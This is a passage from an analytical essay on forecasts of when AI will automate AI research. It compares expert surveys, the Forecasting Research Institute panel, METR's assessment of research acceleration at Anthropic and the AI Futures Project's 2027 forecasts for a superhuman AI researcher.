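Full automation of labor (FAOL) should come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), yet in all three published rounds the forecast date for FAOL was more than sixty years later, and in 2023 the gap was 69 years. Each respondent answered questions about either tasks (HLMI) or occupations (FAOL), so the gap doesn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But the surveys assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held roughly the same views. The difference between the questions must therefore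 have caused most of the gap.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon's working day may make full automation seem further off than thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Some respondents may also have thought FAOL meant that machines had actually replaced workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility, or thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when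 they read "task".

The disruption clause probably explains little of this, since respondents would have to expect a catastrophe that set science back enough to delay automation by most of a century. Picturing particular jobs seems a more plausible cause. If that is the cause, it is unclear which date to prefer, because the people who had pictured particular jobs had thought in more detail but had also just focused on the hardest cases.

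The other difference in wording, whether respondents are given probabilities or years, is small but doubles the estimated wait. In 2023, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The gap already appears in the raw answers. The median respondent in the first group gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second gave it 30 per cent within 20 years and 50 per cent only within 40. Perhaps people asked to name the year of an even chance assume there is one in the foreseeable future, whereas people asked for the probability of something extraordinary start from a low number. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight, which produces the date of 2047.

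The team also repeated Hanson's question about how far each respondent's subfield had come in the same survey. The median answer implied that, without any acceleration, the subfield would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years from the direct question about HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL.

Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. Combined with his median method, this gives a 20 per cent chance that all tasks or occupations will be automated by 2048, a 50 per cent chance by 2073 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. He argues that readers will remember a single number whatever the researchers do, and that they currently remember the earlier one. Of 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

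A drawback of pooling is that 2073 answers a question no respondent was asked. A seed AI cannot come later than either milestone, so the HLMI date of 2047 is the tighter and more useful limit. But similar researchers gave 2116 when they were asked about jobs. Adamczewski remarks that a purist might conclude that expert opinion on the matter is unstable or undefined, not merely divided.

Changes between survey rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. The 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same mix of question wordings, so the mix cannot explain why the estimated date fell by thirteen years. Within a single survey, the two versions of the question give dates that differ by more than that.

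### A panel that forecasts its own vote

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run since June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions. The panel's roughly 300 experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to about 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

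The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey about AGI that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human work. The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

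Like Good's guess of 1979, the 2050 date is conditional, since it covers only the 80 per cent of cases in which the panel does agree. Someone who held exactly these views would reach an overall chance of 50 per cent when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the probabilities given for 2050 and 2065, so the date would be about 2057.

That is later than the AI Impacts survey's 2047, even though the milestone is easier and the panel answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. Any system that meets the HLMI standard can do all non-physical work, so it would normally count as AGI here too. The date may be later partly because many panellists are economists or policy specialists, not AI researchers, and because the institute reports the median expert's estimate, while AI Impacts averages respondents' curves.

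The panellists were also predicting a vote on whether AGI has arrived, which is slightly different from predicting its arrival. The institute uses such questions because it wants to score its forecasters, and anyone can count the panel's votes even if people in 2050 still argue about whether AGI exists.

This led to an error in the panel's first report, in 2025, which said that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would, among other things, compress years of research into days or weeks. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that the institute had instead asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events.

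The share of votes a panellist predicts for an outcome can be far from the probability she gives it. Suppose she believes that rapid progress is 23 per cent likely, and expects 86 per cent of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent to do so if it does not. Her expected share is 0.23 × 86 + 0.77 × 20, or about 35 per cent. The institute penalises the squared error, so she should expect to score best by answering 35 rather than 23. A panellist who misunderstood the question might write 23, and at least one superforecaster has admitted to misreading it.

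Another forum writer, Yarrow Bouchard, first noticed the problem. The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid". It defended the approach, partly because it trusts the panel as a whole more than any one expert. It also replied that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, because each was supported by several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that some questions must be scoreable but would also ask people directly what they believe. The correction fixed the description of the result, but nobody can tell how many people answered which question.

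The 2026 question about AGI is better because it asks for a probability, but it is the probability of a majority vote, and titotal's arithmetic shows how that can differ from the probability of the event. Suppose a panellist thinks an event is 23 per cent likely. If she expects the majority to vote "yes" 90 per cent of the time when it has happened and 20 per cent of the time when it hasn't, she should put the chance of a "yes" vote at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36 per cent. With AGI, the panel seems more likely to vote "yes" too late than too early, because it would take time to establish that a system is capable in every non-physical occupation. If the panel needed three years to be convinced, a "yes" vote in 2050 would mean that AGI had arrived in 2047.

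### How far to trust the dates

Critics of the AI Impacts survey often suspect that people who worry about AI were more likely to answer it. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that 95 per cent of those who started the survey in 2023 finished it, and that respondents answered on average 96 per cent of the ordinary questions they saw. Only 7.6 per cent said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts or activists drove the result, but it also means that most respondents were estimating a date for something they had not thought much about.

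Some groups answered less often than others. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person contacted, and those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84 per cent as likely. The Asian-educated group expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so its lower response rate made the combined date slightly too late. But even if this group made up half of the field, it would still give 42 per cent of the answers, and the date would move by about one year (0.08 × 11), much less than the 17-year difference between the two versions of the HLMI question.

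The accuracy of past forecasts is a better test, though so far it can be checked only for events a few years ahead. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 respondents' forecasts for particular tasks. By his reckoning, they had expected nine milestones to be reached by early 2023, and ten were. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, was 0.21, where zero is perfect and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score would have been worse if all their predicted waiting times had been 1.5 times as long (0.26) or shorter by the same factor (0.29), so they showed no strong lean towards optimism or pessimism.

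Forecasts since then have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about several global risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with events. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had considered 8.6 per cent likely and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The same forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to collect far more of it.

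The expert panel soon made a similar mistake. In November and December 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast within a few months at most. However, the test was small. A reader of the post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

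In the spring of 2026, AI progress again nearly overtook the experts' forecast. The panel forecast how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which passed the public's forecast and came within 20 minutes of the experts'.

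The long-range dates may also be too late, but the short-range errors are weaker evidence of this than they seem. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions had no detectable relation to their views on risks up to 2100. Short-range forecasts also haven't always been too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines another survey, in which the median forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on these questions as those who expected it later.

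Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still be decades apart on AGI if they disagree about how much of real work the benchmarks capture. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. If both predicted the next benchmark score correctly, neither would have a reason to change his date.

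## What experts say when asked about self-improvement itself

Most surveys ask experts when HLMI or AGI will arrive. A few surveys, interviews and workshops have instead asked about AI research itself, and how fast AI would improve once machines were doing that research. The answers are harder to sum up in a single year like 2047, partly because responses to the survey question that comes closest to asking about seed AI contradict other responses in the same survey.

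### Automating the job of AI researcher

Before respondents estimated a date for FAOL, AI Impacts (2022) asked them when each of four jobs, including AI researcher, would become "fully automatable" by the same standard as FAOL. For AI researchers, that standard is close to the SAR milestone, so machines should meet it when a seed AI arrives or slightly later. The 2016 and 2023 surveys included the same four jobs.

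*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) groups the 2016 answers by the region where respondents studied as undergraduates. Those who studied in Europe gave an even chance that the AI researcher's job could be automated within 80 years, compared with 109 years for Asia and 124 for North America. Even the European date, 2096, is 35 years later than the same survey's date for HLMI. All three groups expected machines to replace surgeons much sooner, in 31 to 46 years. The date for AI researchers has since moved earlier, while the dates for the other three jobs have moved later. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 results, the date for AI researchers still fell between those for HLMI (2047) and FAOL (2116).

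That order makes no sense, because HLMI by definition includes AI research. The 2016 answers from Asia are even more plainly contradictory, because they put the automation of AI researchers about five years after the automation of all jobs. Only 97 people answered the question about all jobs that year, so each regional figure probably comes from 30 people or fewer. A few unusual answers could have caused the contradiction. A small sample cannot explain the 2023 gap between the estimates for AI researchers and HLMI, because hundreds of people answered that year.

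The dates for particular research tasks make the job date look stranger still.

| What machines can do | Even chance by (2023 survey) |
|---|---|
| Download and fine-tune an open-source language model | 2028 at the latest |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 2035 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | 2042 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 2047 |
| The job of AI researcher | After HLMI, before FAOL |
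| Every occupation (FAOL) | 2116 |

The 2042 milestone requires a machine to take a one-sentence research question and, with no further help, produce a paper that a leading conference could accept. AI researchers also choose the questions, allocate computing time and supervise other people, so it is reasonable to expect machines to be able to do the whole job some years after they can produce such a paper, but no later than HLMI.

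The most likely cause is that picturing a particular job seems to lead people to give later dates, which is probably also why the FAOL and HLMI estimates differ. Here the respondents were also picturing their own job. They know its difficulties far better than those of truck driving, and they may like to think that they are hard to replace. When AI Impacts asked which occupation would be among the last to be automatable, 91 people named one in the "computer and mathematical" category, more than in any other. Respondents also skipped one version of the AI-researcher question more often than any other question in the survey, though 90 per cent of those who saw it still answered.

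The same survey can also give a much earlier date for automated AI research. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, applies the HLMI answers to AI research and reports that more than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance of automating all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044. He notes in a footnote that other wordings led to different results, which suggests that the forecasts are not robust. His reading seems the better one because it follows from the definition of HLMI, but the respondents were not thinking about AI research when they answered.

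### Whether an explosion would follow

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked each participant one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, and 879 people answered. For the first question, respondents read an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development (R&D), the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years, then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even chance", meaning 41 to 60 per cent.

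That median makes opinion look slightly more favourable than it was. In the full results from AI Impacts, 47 per cent of respondents called the argument unlikely or quite unlikely, and 29 per cent called it likely or quite likely. The share giving it at least an even chance rose only from 50 per cent in 2016 to 53 per cent in 2023. Over the same period, the expected date for HLMI came forward by 14 years, so researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner without becoming much more convinced that it would speed up its own development.

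The other two questions asked respondents to assume that HLMI exists. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of HLMI, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within thirty. The thirty-year median for such machines was 50 per cent in 2016.

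In 2016, AI researchers were asked how likely it was that vastly superhuman machines would exist two years after HLMI, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 25 per cent. Most of them evidently disagree with Good, on whose view the chance should be high because a seed AI would soon reach HLMI and then pass far beyond it.

The first question drew more optimistic answers than the second. The median answers to the second were 20 per cent after two years and 80 per cent after thirty. If, after the first two years, a speed-up that has not yet begun has the same chance of beginning each year, those medians imply about 31 per cent after five years. That is below the 41 to 60 per cent that the median respondent gave the argument. The word "could" may account for the difference, because a respondent can accept that a feedback loop could make progress ten times as fast and still doubt that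 it will.

### Which research tasks would go first

Interviews better explain why people disagree. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI and published the results in August 2024. The participants' work included forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and reading other people's research. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging.

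The participants differed on how far automation would go. Two expected that within five years, AI agents would write the code and run the experiments from a researcher's plain-language description. Judging by how these two spent their time, that would automate half or more of their work. Two others expected coding assistants to improve but have only a modest effect, and the remaining four fell in between. One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 per cent an extremely optimistic upper limit.

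The interviewees thought that forming hypotheses and doing analysis would be harder to automate because these tasks require deep reasoning about new situations. They take relatively few hours, but a project can fail if somebody does them badly. The interviewees also saw reliability and planning for open-ended goals as obstacles. Some researchers also need to know their own code well, which they might not if an AI wrote it.

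If people did the other half of the work at their old pace, research would at most double in speed, so even the two optimists were describing something well short of a seed AI. They have so far been closer to the truth on coding, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code less than two years later. But coding is only part of the job, and the share of code an AI writes can differ from the share of researchers' hours it saves.

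*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) presents the findings of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It arranges the same kinds of work as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Toner and colleagues knew of benchmarks for engineering and experiments, but of none for ideas or strategy. A seed AI would need all four, so the benchmarks may reveal little about the hardest parts until shortly before the whole process is automatic. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next for some indication of when it will reach the top.

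### How much faster progress would become

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 superforecasters, whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029 (*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR, 2025).

They measured progress in "effective compute", the amount of computing that older methods would have needed to match a newer model. It therefore reflects both larger computers and better methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing as its predecessor, and its methods need half as much for the same performance, its effective compute is four times as large. Progress counts as three times faster if effective compute grows by the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The last such period begins in January 2027. If effective compute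 grew fourfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow 64-fold (4³) a year in the two-year period.

The median expert considered this 20 per cent likely and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups doubted that companies could add physical computing power much faster than before. They thought rapid gains would most likely come from "post-training", the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

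METR then asked how various test results would change these forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their estimate to 18 per cent, while the experts would barely change theirs, at 20.5 per cent. Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would hardly change either group's forecast, because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. The condition closest to a seed AI was a consensus among a panel of experts that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

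The two groups disagreed much more about effects outside AI research. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The median expert put the chance of each above 18 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it below 0.5 per cent. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took such a speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow any effects.

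METR treats these results as only suggestive. The experts were few and not representative of AI researchers, and participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more. The pilot is most useful for showing that participants disagreed less about whether AI can speed up research than about how faster research would affect the rest of the world.

In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its larger expert panel about indirect signs of the same feedback loop, which are easier to score. One was the programming test on which AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast almost at once. Another was the combined capacity of the largest kind of data centre, which the median expert expected to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, well within the International Energy Agency's projections. A third was the market value of leading AI companies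 per employee, which the median expert expected to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040, or about 7 per cent a year until 2030 and less than 5 per cent a year after that.

Growth that slows after 2030 is hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion in the 2030s. If AI could do a company's research without its staff, the company's value per employee would probably rise much faster. But a median forecast doesn't show how likely people think extreme outcomes are, and the same experts expect AI to replace many staff at some companies. They gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032, at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion or more.

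### Why new evidence may not settle it

The CSET workshop brought together people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. They agreed that companies already use their best models to build better ones, and most expected this to increase. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one now, but they differed widely on how likely it is. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards systems far beyond human ability or slower progress that levels off much earlier.

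Toner and colleagues trace the division to different views of how automation works. In one, AI takes over more and more of the research and each improvement speeds up the next, so a productivity gain of 20 per cent grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In a less dramatic view, AI also does more and more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to keep the acceleration going. The first view corresponds to a value of *r* above 1 in the series that describes Good's argument, and the second to a value below 1.

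Other participants expected people to remain essential. AI might write code and run experiments but be unable to devise a new research programme or operate a data centre, so the slow work left to people would limit the overall speed. Or progress might keep creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, in which case research could become very fast with people still central to it.

The same observation often fits more than one of these pictures. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and an optimist as a fault in the software tools that somebody would soon fix. When AI automates a larger share of research tasks, an optimist expects the remaining tasks to follow more quickly. A sceptic replies that the first tasks automated were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress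 on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

If researchers at AI companies keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, that would support the view that people will remain essential. Running out of such work would be strong evidence against that view.

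The participants also disagreed about whether an AI that can do AI research could do much else. Some found it self-evident that such a system would be good at many other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could succeed in fields like manufacturing or medicine. The answer also affects how far apart the dates of a seed AI and HLMI would be. If the second group is right, there would be a delay between full automation inside AI companies and large effects outside them, which would give governments some time to respond.

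### What AI companies' staff report

People who work at AI companies have the best view of how much their models contribute to research. At the workshop, a highly successful machine-learning researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a leading company had used its internal tools to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Anthropic has written that problems its security engineers used to spend 10 to 15 minutes tracing by hand now take a third of the time. Toner and colleagues found in private conversations that such use is widespread, not just a marketing claim.

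People remember the tasks on which AI saved them hours, so these examples show what it can do at its best but are weak evidence of its average effect. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down, and they warn that researchers can misjudge their own productivity. The reports are therefore better evidence of what companies use AI for than of how much it has sped up their research.

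Companies also announce dates. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is 15 months away and at least 19 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date for automating the same job. Like Yudkowsky's target date of 2005, this is partly a statement of intent. OpenAI has far more money than Yudkowsky's institute had and has seen results from unreleased models, so its date deserves more weight than his did. But it also has more to gain from being believed, because a near date can attract investors and talented staff.

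Commercial interest can also lead a company to reveal too little. If automated research gives it an advantage over its competitors, it may keep its best model for its own use and not disclose how well the model works. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. The academics who make up much of the AI Impacts sample have less to gain from predicting an early date, but they have less access to unreleased models, and they were estimating when machines could do their own jobs.

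A company's spending would be harder to fake than its announcements. Toner and colleagues propose comparing how much computing power a company gives to experiments designed mainly by AI with how much it gives to those designed mainly by people. They also recommend watching whether it lays off junior research engineers while still hiring research scientists, which would suggest that it expects to automate the engineering soon but not the science. Hiring could be a late signal, though, because a company might stop relying on its researchers well before it stops employing them.

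## Forecasts drawn from the measured speed of AI research

A newer way to forecast when a seed AI will arrive is to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research, then extend the trend to the point where research no longer needs people. This requires data that companies seldom share, such as test scores for unreleased models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR study such data. Within a week of METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027.

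### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's public account of the work is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the report, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

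Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows Anthropic's score rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR puts the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

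That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and the ratio then ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no speed-up, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large as the step from 140 to 150 depends on how much harder one assumes the newly solved tasks are. The size of the speed-up therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of scale.

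When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change. However, the unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a single jump, when Anthropic built Mythos, could explain the whole effect in the public models, but that the newer internal models rule this out.

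Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could say when a conclusion depended on redacted material, and it adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

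The public evidence alone therefore places the ratio somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9. The narrower claim, that progress has about doubled, depends on trusting METR. Trusting METR is better than trusting a company's announcement, since METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions. But METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

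METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

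AI was mostly helping people do more research rather than doing it alone. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet achieve anything major by itself in the parts of training that matter most, though some researchers saw early signs that this could soon change. These systems are still only precursors to a seed AI.

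In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how this could be true even if the company as a whole progressed only twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose training compute keeps growing at its old pace and total growth doubles. If software had supplied half of the old growth, it would have to improve three times as fast, because it would now need to supply one and a half times the old total instead of half of it. If software had supplied two thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

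Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. A faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold, which is close to what the staff reported. She compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

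The result is sensitive to the square root, which gives labour a weight of one half. If the weight were one third, the same software progress would take 8 to 27 times as much labour. By Cotra's argument, anyone who doubts that Anthropic's researchers work ten times as fast also has a reason to doubt that AI has caused most of a doubling.

Staff polls are very loose evidence of how much AI speeds up research, as METR says, and more solid measures give smaller numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued in July that a researcher's total output had still more than doubled under every standard economic model he tried, provided that the code was as good as before. Others at METR disagreed.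 In the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if that meant a gain as useful as everyone doing everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning line that the company crosses when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said the speed-up had not reached a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning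 threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it might imminently cross its line for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

### How the AI Futures Project gets to 2027

The AI Futures Project is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. For most of 2026, its forecasters thought real progress was slower than in the scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 per cent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) still forecast that AI would not replace a company's software engineers until about mid-2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave the earliest dates in the group, put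 the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50 per cent.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after it came out. They separated AI's contribution from the rest and estimated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, AI adds 0.72, for a total of 1.72. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this puts the real world five months ahead of AI 2027.

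They then tried several ways of extending recent trends to SAR.

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
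| Uplift per index point | The extra research speed that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated histories that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Of these methods, the extrapolation of research taste makes the least dramatic assumption, that progress continues at its recent pace and never speeds up again. The earlier of its two dates falls in the third quarter of 2027, whether or not the model accounts for uncertainty about its parameters. The date based on uplift per index point is December if the staff reports are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all the speed-up has come since.

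The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use about a year of data from one company and two use the same staff polls. If METR's ratio or the poll results are too high, several of the dates are too early.

The last method in the table uses the group's full model, which simulates many possible histories of AI progress with different settings. Lifland and colleagues kept only the histories in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. Among those, the median date for SAR is February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because most histories that reach 1.7 by November follow a steeper path.

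Only a few histories could pass this filter. Three months earlier, even the version of the model with Kokotajlo's settings had put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. Mowshowitz reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

When a model gives an event that low a probability and the event seems to happen, one should lose some confidence in the model. If a forecaster was 90 per cent sure that the model was sound, and thinks the speed-up had a 4 per cent chance if it was and a 30 per cent chance if it was not, her confidence should fall to 0.036/(0.036 + 0.030), or 55 per cent, after the speed-up. Filtering keeps the model and changes only its settings. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in the model itself, but reached no strong conclusions. Alternatively, the model may have been right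 and METR's estimate may be too high.

All of the group's authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that TED-AI, their term for AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

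### Returns to research effort

The time between the first and second milestones depends largely on the returns to research effort, which economists call *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling that total would make software four times as efficient. It has the same threshold as the ratio of successive gains in Good's argument, but researchers can try to estimate *r* from data.

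Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes two opposing effects once AI does all the research. Better software means more or better AI researchers on the same computers, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If the stock of computers is fixed, doubling software efficiency doubles the research done per month, while the effort needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

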